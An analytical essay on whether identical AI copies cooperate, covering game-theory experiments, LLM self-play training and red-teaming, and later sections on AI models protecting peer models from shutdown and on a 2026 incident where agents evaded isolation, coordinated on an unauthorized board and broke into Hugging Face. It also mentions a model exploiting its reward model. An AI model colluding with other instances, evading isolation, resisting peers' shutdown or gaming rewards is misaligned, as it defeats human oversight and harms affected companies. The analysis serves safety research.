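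The same point came up in an online exchange about why AlphaZero would not learn kindness. One commenter blamed the game, since AlphaZero can win only if its opponent loses, and suggested that a different game would have taught it to accommodate others, such as one in which some players try to win at Go while others try to arrange the stones into a smiley face. Another commenter replied that a player would learn to anticipate the others' moves but not to accommodate their preferences, unless they could take revenge. On this view, kindness has to come from the reward, and a relationship can benefit both sides without either being kind, as with brewers and yeast.

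The two commenters disagree about whether changing the game is enough. We can test this by giving two copies a game in which both could gain and varying only the reward assignment.

### A prisoner's dilemma with one weight

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, but two defectors each score less than two cooperators.

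Suppose that one player cooperates with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$. The first player's average return is

$$V(p, q) = 3pq + 5(1-p)q + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p + 4q - pq$$

Suppose two copies share a single weight that sets this probability to 0.5 for both. Each copy's average return is then 2.25. If only one copy's probability rose to 0.6, its return would fall to 2.10 (the slope at 0.5 is −1.5). If both rose to 0.6, each copy's return would rise to 2.44 (the slope at 0.5 is +2).

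Own-role reward follows the first of these slopes, as in zero-sum games. It lowers the shared probability of cooperating until both copies always defect and get 1 each. Pooled reward follows the slope for a joint change, so it raises that probability until both always cooperate and get 3 each. One-side reward also follows the slope for a joint change, but its effect depends on whether the policy's input includes its role.

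| | Role hidden | Role visible |
|---|---|---|
| Own-role reward | Both defect | Both defect |
| Pooled reward | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| One-side reward (role 1's return) | Both cooperate | Role 1 defects, role 2 cooperates |

In the bottom right cell, one copy gets 5 and the other gets 0. In every cell, the copies have identical weights and could gain by cooperating, but whether they cooperate depends on how rewards are assigned.

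This supports the second commenter, at least for a game played once. It leaves open the exception for revenge, since a player cheated in a single game can't retaliate.

### Learning to retaliate

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can respond to the other's earlier moves. The best-known policy is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's previous move. Two players using tit for tat cooperate throughout, and neither can gain by defecting if future rounds matter enough.

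Ordinary learners rarely find this policy. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Foerster, Chen and colleagues trained pairs of players on a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Each player had its own five weights, which set its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round.

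The ordinary learners, which the paper calls naive, each followed the slope of their own return as if the other player would never change. The alternative method, LOLA, assumes that the opponent is about to take a learning step of its own. Player 1 then tries to increase

$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

where $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ are the two players' weights, $V^1$ and $V^2$ are their expected returns, and $\eta$ is the size of the opponent's step. The step $\Delta\theta^2$ depends on player 1's weights. If player 1 punishes defection, for example, the opponent's next step will be towards cooperation, which benefits player 1. LOLA takes account of this benefit and a naive learner doesn't.

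The researchers ran each pairing 50 times. They also tried matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Its only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time.

| | Average reward per round, prisoner's dilemma | Players using tit for tat | Players at equilibrium, matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −1.98 | 20.8% | 0% |
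| Two LOLA learners | −1.06 | 81.0% | 98.8% |

The rewards show that the naive learners defected almost all the time, while the LOLA learners mostly cooperated even though they had different weights. In matching pennies, the same learning rule produced sound competitive play. So LOLA leads players to cooperate where they can profit by influencing each other, not in every game.

Foerster and colleagues found the same difference in the Coin Game, where a red player and a blue player collect coins on a grid. A player earns one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA learners took were their own colour.

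### A policy that does not cooperate with its copy

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, so an opponent that keeps learning may still find a way to exploit it. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) instead trained a policy against a "detective", an opponent that approximates the best possible reply to the policy's current behavior. The full method also trains the policy against a copy of itself. The researchers tested the method with and without this self-play, which gives direct evidence of how a policy treats its copy when both could gain.

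In a prisoner's dilemma of six rounds, the version without self-play learned to defect in the first round and then repeat the other player's previous move. This works well against the detective, which learns that it has to cooperate first. But when two copies with identical weights play each other, both defect in the first round and then keep repeating each other's defection until the end, although both could do better by cooperating.

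With self-play included, the policy learned ordinary tit for tat, and its copies cooperated. The kind of self-play matters here, because it is not the kind that trained AlphaZero. The update multiplies both players' actions by player 1's return, so it is one-side reward. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that in a symmetric game this is equivalent to sharing rewards. When identical policies play each other, every course of play is exactly as likely as its mirror image, in which the players have swapped moves and returns. The two players' average returns are therefore equal for any weights $\theta$, and each is half of the total:

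$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta}[R^1] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta}[R^2] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta}[R^1 + R^2]$$

A change to the shared weights that raises player 1's average return must also raise the players' total return. In a zero-sum game the total is fixed, so the same update has no effect on average. The researchers added this update to their method because they wanted the policy to cooperate with itself, and they evidently did not expect identical weights alone to make it do so.

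The Coin Game gave similar results. Copies trained with the full method scored 0.33 against each other, close to the 0.34 that two players get by always cooperating. Copies trained without self-play failed to cooperate with each other and took advantage of an opponent that always cooperated. The paper also tested six policies trained separately with POLA, a refinement of LOLA. Four cooperated with their own copies and two did not. Identical weights can't explain that difference, since all six played exact copies of themselves.

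### One table for two players

Own-role reward can teach copies to cooperate in a repeated game, even though the one-shot calculation suggests they would learn to defect. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) studies two copies that share a single table of eight numbers. For each of the four possible results of the last round, the table gives one estimate of the future reward from cooperating and another for defecting. Each copy normally chooses the action with the higher estimate. The learning rule, called Q-learning, then adjusts the estimate for one copy's action using that copy's own reward.

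The copies can learn a policy known as Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move last round and defects otherwise. If one copy defects against another that uses Pavlov, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperating. A single defection therefore brings a gain now and a loss one round later. If $\gamma$ is the weight that the players give to a reward one round away, defecting doesn't pay when

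$$\gamma > \frac{r_{DC} - r_{CC}}{r_{CC} - r_{DD}}$$

where $r_{DC}$ is the reward for defecting against a cooperator, $r_{CC}$ the reward for mutual cooperation, and $r_{DD}$ the reward for mutual defection. With the payoffs used above, this would require $\gamma$ to be greater than 1, so Pavlov could never hold. If we reduce the lone defector's payoff from 5 to 4, $\gamma$ only has to exceed 0.5.

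We can follow the learning with these reduced payoffs and $\gamma = 0.6$. Suppose the copies start by defecting, and the table contains these estimates:

| Last round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 4 | 5 |
| Both cooperated | 6 | 7 |

Defecting also has the higher estimate after a round in which the copies made different moves. All the estimates in the first row are too high, because defecting forever is worth only $1/(1 - 0.6) = 2.5$. As the copies keep defecting, the 5 falls towards 2.5, and once it drops below 4, both copies cooperate. Defecting still has the higher estimate in the second row, so they then alternate between defecting and cooperating, and the 7 falls towards 4.375. When it drops below 6, they also cooperate after a round in which both cooperated. The estimate for doing so then rises from 6 towards 7.5, so they keep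 cooperating.

If the starting 4 had been a 2, the estimate for defecting would never have fallen below it, and the copies would have defected forever. The game, learning rule, reward assignment and sharing of weights would all have been the same.

Bertrand and colleagues prove that copies with suitable starting values learn to cooperate if they never experiment, and probably do so if they experiment rarely and learn in small steps. In simulations with 100 runs per setting, copies that picked the lower-rated action 20% of the time never learned to cooperate. A small neural network learned to defect in initial training against a random opponent, then learned Pavlov in self-play. Memory also matters, since earlier work found no equilibrium in which learners that cannot see the last round prefer cooperating.

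This case offers some support for the weak claim. Without experimentation, copies that share a table always switch moves in the same round, so neither ever gets 0 by cooperating while the other defects. The proofs rely on this. But sharing a table may not make much difference to the outcome, since the paper also cites simulations in which learners with separate tables cooperated "most of the time".

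### Pricing programs without shared weights

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated firms that used Q-learning programs to set prices. Each program updated its own table, and the programs could communicate only through their prices. Each experiment had 1,000 sessions, and in each session the same programs competed until their behaviour settled down.

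The programs consistently learned to charge well above the competitive price, though usually somewhat less than a monopolist would. High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program that failed to learn might also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues therefore examined what happened when one firm cut its price. The others punished the cut by lowering their own prices, then gradually returned to the old level. The programs also colluded when the firms had different costs and when there were three or four firms, although less strongly than with two.

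The learning was slow, typically taking hundreds of thousands of rounds, so we can't infer from the simulations how often real firms' programs would collude. Some evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software raised profit margins only when several competitors used it, according to a study that Bertrand and colleagues cite. That study can't show whether shared weights mattered, because competing stations might have used the same software. The simulations are more useful on that question, because their programs colluded even though each had learned from its own experience.

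| | Cooperated | Did not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | Q-learners with suitable starting values; Best Response Shaping with self-play | Q-learners with other starting values; Best Response Shaping without self-play |
| Separate weights | LOLA learners; pricing programs | Naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma |

Identical weights are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation, even in games where both players can gain. The weak claim could still be true. Counting the entries in each row would not show whether copies cooperate more often, because these experiments used different games and learning methods.

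### Why a copy might cooperate anyway

The players described so far learned by trial and error. A player that could reason about its situation might cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma simply because it knows the other player is its copy. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation superrationality.

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes a version of Hofstadter's example. Twenty people each receive a letter asking them to answer C or D without consulting the others. Answering C gives every other participant \$2, and answering D gives the person who answers \$5. Everyone cares only about their own money. Each person gets \$38 if all twenty answer C and \$5 if all answer D.

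The usual argument for D is that it leaves a participant \$5 better off whatever the other nineteen do. But if the other nineteen are exact copies of the participant, deciding in exactly the same circumstances, all twenty will give the same answer. Each will get \$38 if they all choose C and \$5 if they all choose D, so C looks like the sensible choice.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, explain the dispute in terms of two theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would give the agent most reason to expect a good outcome. A copy that cooperates can infer that its twin does too, so this theory favours cooperating. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes. One copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so this theory favours defecting.

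The two slopes in the one-weight prisoner's dilemma match these answers. The causal theory uses the slope for changing only one copy, which is −1.5, and the evidential theory uses the slope for changing both together, which is +2. An evidential reasoner can also favor cooperating with an inexact copy. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability $m$, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is then worth $3m$ on average and defecting is worth $m + 5(1 - m)$, so cooperating is better if $m$ is above 5/7, or about 71%.

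*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) builds an equilibrium theory on the same idea, using a score for how similar the players are. With a score of 0, the equilibria are the ordinary Nash equilibria. With a score of 1, copies must play whichever shared strategy is best for all of them, which is to cooperate in this prisoner's dilemma.

This is the best argument that identical weights favour cooperation, but it doesn't give the copies a common objective. Hofstadter's participants want money only for themselves, and they cooperate because each treats their own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. So even if the argument is sound, it supports the weak claim's prediction about cooperation rather than the strong claim about goals.

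### Letting players see how similar they are

Cooperation of this kind can also be stable for players who accept only the causal theory, if their policies can respond to similarity. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a game in which two people each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's code. One simple program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both people submit this program, neither can gain by switching to another, because any change in the code makes the other program defect. This also makes the arrangement fragile, since two programs that differ by one harmless line would defect against each other.

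*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) relaxes this condition. Its players see only a number that measures how different their policies are. In the simplest example, each policy is a threshold, $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$, and a player cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than its threshold. That observation is the true difference plus random noise between 0 and 1:

$$d_i = |\theta_1 - \theta_2| + Z_i$$

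With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 again and both thresholds at 1, the true difference is 0, so both players always cooperate and get 3. If player 1 lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect sometimes, the true difference becomes 0.1. Player 1 now cooperates 80% of the time, but player 2's observation also rises, so player 2 cooperates only 90% of the time. Player 1's average return falls from 3 to 2.9, so trying to cheat leaves it worse off.

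The players still have to learn such policies. When they started with random policies and took turns improving their replies to each other, they generally ended up defecting. When the policies were first trained to cooperate with copies and defect against random policies, the players settled into partial cooperation. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) reports a similar difficulty for players that can inspect each other's policies. Naive learners still learned to defect, while LOLA learners could maintain cooperation if they started close to a cooperative policy.

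AlphaZero lacks most of what these arguments require. Its input doesn't identify its opponent, so it can't treat a copy differently from Stockfish. Its search looks for the best move against the opponent's replies and doesn't evaluate what would happen if both copies changed their policies together. White and Black also face different positions, so it is unclear what it would mean for both copies to make the same choice.

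The ability to recognize a twin and reason superrationally would make little difference in a two-player zero-sum game. A superrational copy assumes that its twin will choose the same policy it does. Identical policies break even on average when a coin toss decides who plays which side, so the copy would get the same average result from any shared policy. It would have no reason to prefer cooperation, or even good moves. AlphaZero's hard play against itself is therefore almost no evidence about whether a copy that recognized its twin would cooperate when both could gain.

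### Two against one

Zero-sum games leave room for cooperation when there are more than two players. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Equal Share*, discuss a three-player game that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to make this point. Each player picks 0 or 1. If all three pick the same number, nobody gains or loses. Otherwise, the two who match gain ½ each and the third loses 1. The payoffs always add up to zero, but any two players can gain at the third's expense.

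If all three players toss their own coins, each gets 0 on average. If two of them secretly agree on a number before each round, the third has no better than an even chance of matching them. The third player then loses ½ per round on average, and each partner gains ¼.

Identical weights can create such a partnership without any agreement. In ordinary self-play on this game, a copy does better by picking the number the other copies pick more often, so all three settle on the same number, either 0 or 1. If one network has settled on 0 and another, trained separately, has settled on 1, two copies of the first always beat one copy of the second. The two copies help each other only because they make the same choice, and neither has to recognize the other or have the other's success as a goal.

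The third player could learn to match the two copies if they never changed their pick. Ge and colleagues prove that in some symmetric zero-sum games, no learning method can guarantee an equal share against opponents that share a strategy but can change it from round to round. Two copies can play this way in the majority game if their network switches between 0 and 1 by a rule that the third player can't work out.

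A third copy with the same weights and inputs would follow the rule too, and all three would get 0. The other two could gain at its expense only if they had information it lacked, such as a private signal or a role label that identified which copy to side with. Own-role reward would then favour the partnership, because both partners' returns would rise. So although a zero-sum reward can stop two copies from profiting together, it may give two copies out of three a reason to collude against the third.

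## Language-model copies as opponents and as allies

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model learns to continue human text before anyone trains it to play a game. That text contains many examples of bargaining, loyalty and betrayal, so copies of the model may treat each other in ways they didn't learn from the game's rewards.

Developers have nevertheless trained copies of language models against each other, much as AlphaZero was trained against copies of itself. In some cases, language models have also helped each other without being told to, which is harder to explain.

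### SPIRAL: one model in both seats

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 4 to 8 billion weights on three short text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. Kuhn poker has only three cards. Each player gets one card and decides whether to bet, and the higher card wins unless someone folds. In Simple Negotiation, the players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold.

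One model plays both sides. Before each move, it receives a description of the game and a system prompt, a standing instruction that says which player it is. It then writes out its reasoning and its move. At the end, the winner gets a return of +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw, so the returns always add up to zero. Under this scheme, called own-role reward, training reinforces everything a player wrote, including the reasoning, according to that player's own return.

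Scoring can remove gains that copies could otherwise share. In Simple Negotiation, the players value the goods differently, so a trade can leave both with goods that they value more. But the player whose goods are worth more at the end wins, according to *Breaking the Impasse*. Suppose both players hold goods worth 20 to them, and a trade would raise the first player's total to 25 and the second's to 28. Both would gain, but the first player would fall behind, so it has a reason to refuse. OpenAI Five's engineers removed shared gains in a similar way when they subtracted the enemy team's rewards.

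### Why each role needs its own baseline

Liu and colleagues describe self-play in these games as using "the same model to optimize for opposing objectives". They found that this made training unstable unless each role had its own baseline, a running average of the returns for that role in that game. The advantage is the return minus this baseline.

By the end of one training run, the first player was winning 62.4% of games against its copy. If we treat this as a single game without draws, the first player's average return is about +0.25 and the second player's is about −0.25.

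| Result for the player | Return | Baseline | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player wins | +1 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Second player loses | −1 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| First player loses | −1 | +0.25 | −1.25 |
| Second player wins | +1 | −0.25 | +1.25 |

A win from the weaker role gets a larger advantage, because less of the win is due to the role. The two players' advantages still add up to zero in every game, so the baselines don't give the copies a shared goal. A single baseline for both roles would be useless, because each game would add a return and its negative to the same average and keep it close to zero.

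When the researchers removed the baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and the model produced little more than the word "bet". The paper gives different timings for this collapse, ranging from 100 to 200 training steps. The model's score on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%. With the baselines in place, the reasoning settled at 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

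The researchers attribute the collapse to noise in the training signal. An agreement between the two copies to take it easy is a poor explanation, because neither could gain from it on average. Without a baseline, training reinforces whatever the favoured player wrote, good or bad, and discourages whatever the other player wrote. These errors cancel on average, but they may not in a real run, which learns from a limited number of games.

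### Did the SPIRAL copies play hard?

The main purpose of SPIRAL was to improve reasoning outside the games. Training on all three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The 8-billion-weight version rose from 39.5% to 49.6%. Models that had already had more training gained less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, rose from 23.9% to 25.9%.

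Playing a copy worked better than playing a fixed opponent. After training on Kuhn poker alone, the 4-billion-weight model scored 43.4% on the benchmarks with self-play, but 33.4%, slightly below its starting score, when trained against one of Google's Gemini models. It won 62.5% of its games against Gemini late in training, but Liu and colleagues think it had found moves that exploited that particular opponent. In self-play, the current model won only 51% to 52% of its games against the version from 16 steps earlier, which is roughly what we should expect when the opponent improves at nearly the same rate.

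We can again check whether the copies were going easy on each other by looking at results against outsiders. Across the three training games, the model's average win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 18.2% to 47.1%. As with AlphaZero, the inputs don't identify the opponent, so a model that had learned to go easy on copies would probably have gone easy on Gemini too.

This evidence is weaker than AlphaZero's victories over Stockfish, and the copies learned to compete only to a modest standard. Before training, the model did worse against Gemini at both tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker than a player choosing random moves, so some of the improvement probably came from learning to make legal moves. The ordinary instruction-tuned version, without SPIRAL training, averaged 49.1% on the same three games.

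### A copy that sets the questions

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the Challenger, writes an instruction, and another copy, the Solver, carries it out. A special prompt puts the model in the Challenger's role. A separate reward model scores the answers.

In the first version, the Solver's reward for an answer is the answer's score. The Challenger's reward for an instruction is minus the average score, $V$, of the Solver's answers to it. The two copies' average rewards are therefore $V$ and $-V$, and the Challenger gains by finding instructions that the Solver handles badly. In the paper's examples, the Challenger's instructions go from a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones to a request, after 1,000 rounds of training, for a submarine that can dive to 100 metres on one scuba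 tank.

This zero-sum version worked in the main experiment. In 40.1% of comparisons, an outside judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. The baseline is one third, because the paper treats wins, losses and ties as equally likely when the original model is compared with itself. Ordinary training on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions, reached 40.9%.

In some other runs, though, the play eventually degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the Solver began answering most questions in the programming language Python, whether or not that helped. It was exploiting the reward model, which evidently gave such answers high scores. The two copies were still competing, because a higher score for the Solver meant a lower reward for the Challenger.

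The researchers' remedy was to add a second score, for quality, to both copies' rewards. A frozen version of the original model awards up to seven points, for example for a clear instruction and a useful answer. If $V_Q$ is the average quality score, the copies' average rewards become

$$\text{Solver: } V + V_Q \qquad \text{Challenger: } -V + V_Q$$

and their total is $2V_Q$ rather than zero. The copies still compete over $V$, but they now have a common interest in $V_Q$. The Challenger can even gain from an instruction that the Solver answers well, as long as the quality score rises by more than the other score.

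With this change, Kuba and colleagues found that they could continue training more or less indefinitely. The difference was clearest when they started from the model that had already trained on Alpaca. The zero-sum version lowered its win rate from 40.9% to 40.0%, while the new version raised it to 43.1%. However, the new version did worse on the kind of questions people ask chatbots, probably because the Challenger had drifted toward tidy, structured instructions.

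We can't tell whether the copies cooperated in any stronger sense. The quality score could have helped just by removing each copy's individual incentive to produce nonsense.

### A copy that attacks and a copy that defends

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a safety contest in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to draw out a harmful answer, and the defender has to respond safely. Each copy sees the other's final text but not its reasoning.

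An easy strategy for the defender is to refuse everything. To prevent this, the researchers also have the attacker rewrite harmless requests to look suspicious. The attacker wins points if the defender refuses one of these requests, and the defender wins points if it answers.

These rewards are exactly opposed, but the full rewards also include two other parts. Both copies earn a reward for using the required format, and the attacker earns one for keeping a harmful request harmful or a harmless one harmless. If $F_A$ and $F_D$ are the format rewards and $C_A$ is the attacker's reward for preserving the request's intent, then

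$$R_A + R_D = F_A + F_D + C_A$$

The game is therefore not strictly zero-sum, but that gives the copies a reason to cooperate only if one can raise the other's reward. Each of these extra rewards depends almost entirely on what the copy receiving it has written, so neither copy can do much to raise the other's.

The paper also proves a theorem about an idealized game without the extra rewards, in which a refusal scores zero, a harmful answer scores below zero, and the attacker's score is minus the defender's. At a Nash equilibrium, the defender must average at least zero, because it could get zero by refusing everything. No prompt can make it score below zero, because the attacker could then do better by switching to that prompt. The defender is therefore safe against every prompt, at least as scored by the reward model. The proof assumes that the attacker takes every opportunity to do harm.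 An attacker that spared its copy would leave weaknesses undiscovered, as KataGo's copies did, though for a different reason.

The available results suggest that the attackers kept trying to beat the defender. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training an attacker against a defender that never changed. The attacker trained against the fixed defender settled on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, whereas self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more varied in meaning, by one measure. They also report that self-play cut the success rate of attacks by up to 95% across five models with 3 to 14 billion weights. The theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to these models, since nobody has shown that their training reached an equilibrium.

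### Games that always end the same way

SPIRAL's results come from only three games. Li and colleagues had a language model write 26 more for *GameSmith*. The model wrote the rules of each game but not the code that assigns the rewards, and the researchers tested every game to check that its returns added up to zero. In training, they also penalized players for very long responses, so the rewards were not always zero-sum. Each copy could avoid the penalty by being brief, without the other's help.

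Li and colleagues report that draws, the simplest form of truce, were rare. They did find that SPIRAL's baselines were unreliable, because with so many games, each came up too rarely to give a reliable running average. The model's reasoning scores peaked early, then fell below their starting level for most of the run. A baseline that pooled information from similar games prevented this, which suggests that a noisy training signal was again the cause.

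Conversation games can fail in another way. *Breaking the Impasse* reports experiments with three of them: the negotiation game from SPIRAL; Don't Say It, in which each player tries to get the other to say a secret word; and Two Dollar, in which the players bargain over how to divide a fixed sum. All three are zero-sum, although the copies also receive a reward for following the required format.

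The researchers tracked how varied the results were, using

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{o} p_o \log p_o$$

where $p_o$ is the share of games that end in outcome $o$, which can be a win, a loss or a draw. $H$ is 1 if the three are equally common and 0 if every game ends the same way. If 98% of games had one outcome and 1% had each of the others, it would be about 0.1. With earlier self-play methods, $H$ soon fell almost to zero.

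At that point the model stops learning. If the first player always wins, its return is always +1, its baseline rises to +1, and its advantage falls to zero. The second player's return and baseline are both −1, so its advantage is zero too. Both advantages also fall to zero if every game is a draw. In the negotiation game, the model's play against an outside opponent got worse even as its games against its copy grew longer.

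A fall in $H$ could therefore mean that the copies always draw or that one copy always beats the other. The measure can't distinguish these outcomes, though only the first would look like cooperation. *Breaking the Impasse* instead attributes the problem to a failure to explore. Because a player could say so many things, the copies fall into a narrow way of talking and never discover anything better.

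Its solution, DEPT, gives unusual results more weight. Suppose the first player nearly always wins. During training, its average return has ranged from −0.5 to +0.9, and the second player's has ranged from −0.9 to +0.5. At full strength, DEPT compares a usual result with the top of each player's range and a rare result with the bottom.

| | First player's advantage | Second player's advantage |
|---|---|---|
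| Usual result: first player wins | +0.1 | −1.5 |
| Rare result: second player wins | −0.5 | +1.9 |

Training now strongly pushes the losing player to try something new. These advantages don't add up to zero, even though the returns do. Unlike an ordinary baseline, DEPT's comparison depends on how the game ended, so it can change the average direction of learning as well as reduce noise. The 4-billion-weight model won 32.4% of its negotiation games against three outside models with DEPT, and 16.8% with SPIRAL's method.

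The published results are hard to reconcile, so it is still unclear how readily play collapses. In SPIRAL, a model trained only on the negotiation game won 39.1% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash. In *Breaking the Impasse*, the same 4-billion-weight starting model, trained with SPIRAL's method, won only 14.8% against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Differences in how the researchers ran the method or counted draws might explain the gap.

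### Were any of the copies colluding?

The table compares the systems on the two points that matter most for the claim about copies.

| System | Did the copies' rewards add up to zero? | Easy or degenerate play |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL | Yes | Reasoning disappeared without separate baselines |
| Language Self-Play, first version | Yes | Some runs ended in nonsense or in cheating the judge |
| Language Self-Play, final version | No, both copies also received the quality score | Training remained stable |
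| Self-RedTeam | Only the part for winning | Harmless requests discouraged the defender from refusing everything |
| GameSmith | Yes, apart from a penalty for long responses | Draws were rare, but SPIRAL's baselines were unstable |
| *Breaking the Impasse* | Only the part for winning | Nearly every game ended the same way without DEPT |

None of the failures clearly came from an agreement between copies. Noise, a judge that was easy to fool and a lack of exploration can explain them, and all three could also affect separately trained players. Nie and colleagues' cancellation theorem describes another way learning can stop without any agreement.

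But the researchers were trying to improve reasoning, safety or play, not to detect collusion. A suitable test would check whether a trained model plays less aggressively against its own copy than against an equally strong model with different weights. The models were also small, and in most of the games the copies had nothing to gain by cooperating. The results count against the strong claim in the same way as AlphaZero's, but we can infer little from them about what larger models would do if both copies could benefit.

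### Models that protect other models

The other kind of evidence comes from models that helped each other without instructions to do so. There are four obvious explanations:

- The models have the same weights.
- They have the same or similar rewards, so that what helps one tends to help the others.
- They received similar prompts and responded to them in similar ways.
- They learned from human text to help colleagues, or others like themselves.

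The last explanation can look like the first, because whatever a model learns from text is stored in its weights. But models with different weights have usually learned from much of the same text, so a habit that came from that text should appear between them as well as between copies.

In a 2026 study of "peer preservation", some language models acted to protect another model without being told to. But many of the protected models were not copies of the model that protected them, so identical weights can't explain those cases.

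Habits learned from human text better explain why a model might protect another AI. Stories about people who protect a colleague from being fired or a friend from death are common, and a prompt that calls another AI a "peer" may lead a model to protect it too. Companies also train their models to be considerate, and a model might extend this to other AIs. Both explanations apply whether or not the peer is a copy.

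The prompt itself may cause the behaviour. An experimenter who describes a peer, gives it a history and then announces its shutdown has set up a story with a familiar ending, and the model may be playing a part in it. It might behave differently in routine work where nobody draws attention to the other system. Even if the model is playing a part, it could do real damage if it had the power to act, so the behaviour matters whatever its cause.

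Identical weights could still make a model more likely to protect a peer. To test this, researchers would have to keep the story the same and change only whether the peer is a copy. They would also have to separate the effect of being a copy from the effect of being described as one, since a model has no direct way to compare its weights with another's. If models protected copies more often only when the prompt identified them as copies, the description would be causing the difference.

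### Games against oneself

Researchers have also had language models play public goods games after telling them that they were playing against themselves. In these games, each player chooses how much money to put into a common pot. The pot grows, and the players share it equally regardless of who paid in.

Suppose two players have 10 points each, and the pot grows by 60%. Each point a player contributes becomes 1.6 points, and each player receives 0.8 points.

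| | Other player contributes 10 | Other player contributes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| You contribute 10 | You get 16 | You get 8 |
| You contribute 0 | You get 18 | You get 10 |

Whatever the other player does, you get 2 points more by keeping everything than by contributing everything. But if both players contribute everything, each gets 16 points instead of the 10 they would get if both kept everything. The game is a prisoner's dilemma with more possible choices.

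A model told it was playing itself might contribute more because of superrationality. If both players are certain to make the same choice, the only possible results in the table are 16 each and 10 each. But the model might instead keep the money, reasoning that its copy is as selfish as it is. Believing that the opponent is a copy therefore doesn't, on its own, determine how the model will play.

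These experiments test the effect of a sentence in the prompt telling the model that it is playing itself. The sentence doesn't change the model's weights, so a difference in weights cannot explain a rise or fall in contributions when it appears. The model may respond to the idea of playing itself because its training text includes stories about twins and clones or discussions of this problem. It might respond the same way if the sentence were false.

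A better experiment would vary the sentence and the opponent separately.

| | Opponent is a copy | Opponent is a different model |
|---|---|---|
| Told "you are playing yourself" | True label | False label |
| Told "you are playing another AI" | False label | True label |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of the label, and comparing the columns would show the effect of the opponent. An effect of the opponent wouldn't necessarily show that copies care about each other, since they might coordinate better because they tend to make the same choices. In a repeated game, they could also recognize each other's style from earlier moves.

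The public goods game would provide good evidence for the weak claim if unlabeled copies contributed more to each other than to equally cooperative strangers. It cannot establish the strong claim, because a player whose only goal is to earn points for itself may still have good reasons to cooperate.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of cooperation among AI agents happened outside a game. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well a large group of its agents, language models that can carry out tasks on computers, could hack. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August.

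METR reported that about 1,200 agents were involved in the test. They were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test was scored, more than stealing the answers.

This is much stronger evidence that AI agents can cooperate than a short experiment with invented peers, because the agents worked together on a large scale, against the wishes of the people running the test, and affected a real company. It is also a clear reason not to rely on many instances of a company's models to keep each other in check.

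It is less clear that identical weights were the cause. Even if all 1,200 agents were copies of one model, they were also in the same test, probably had similar instructions and training, and could read each other's messages. A plan on the board could change the behaviour of an agent that found it, just as a prompt would.

Similar rewards offer a particularly simple explanation. If one agent works out how the scoring operates, others can use that knowledge without lowering its score, as long as they aren't competing for a limited number of high scores. Each agent could then gain from sharing information even if it cared only about its own result. AlphaZero's copies are in the opposite position because anything White reveals about its plans can help Black.

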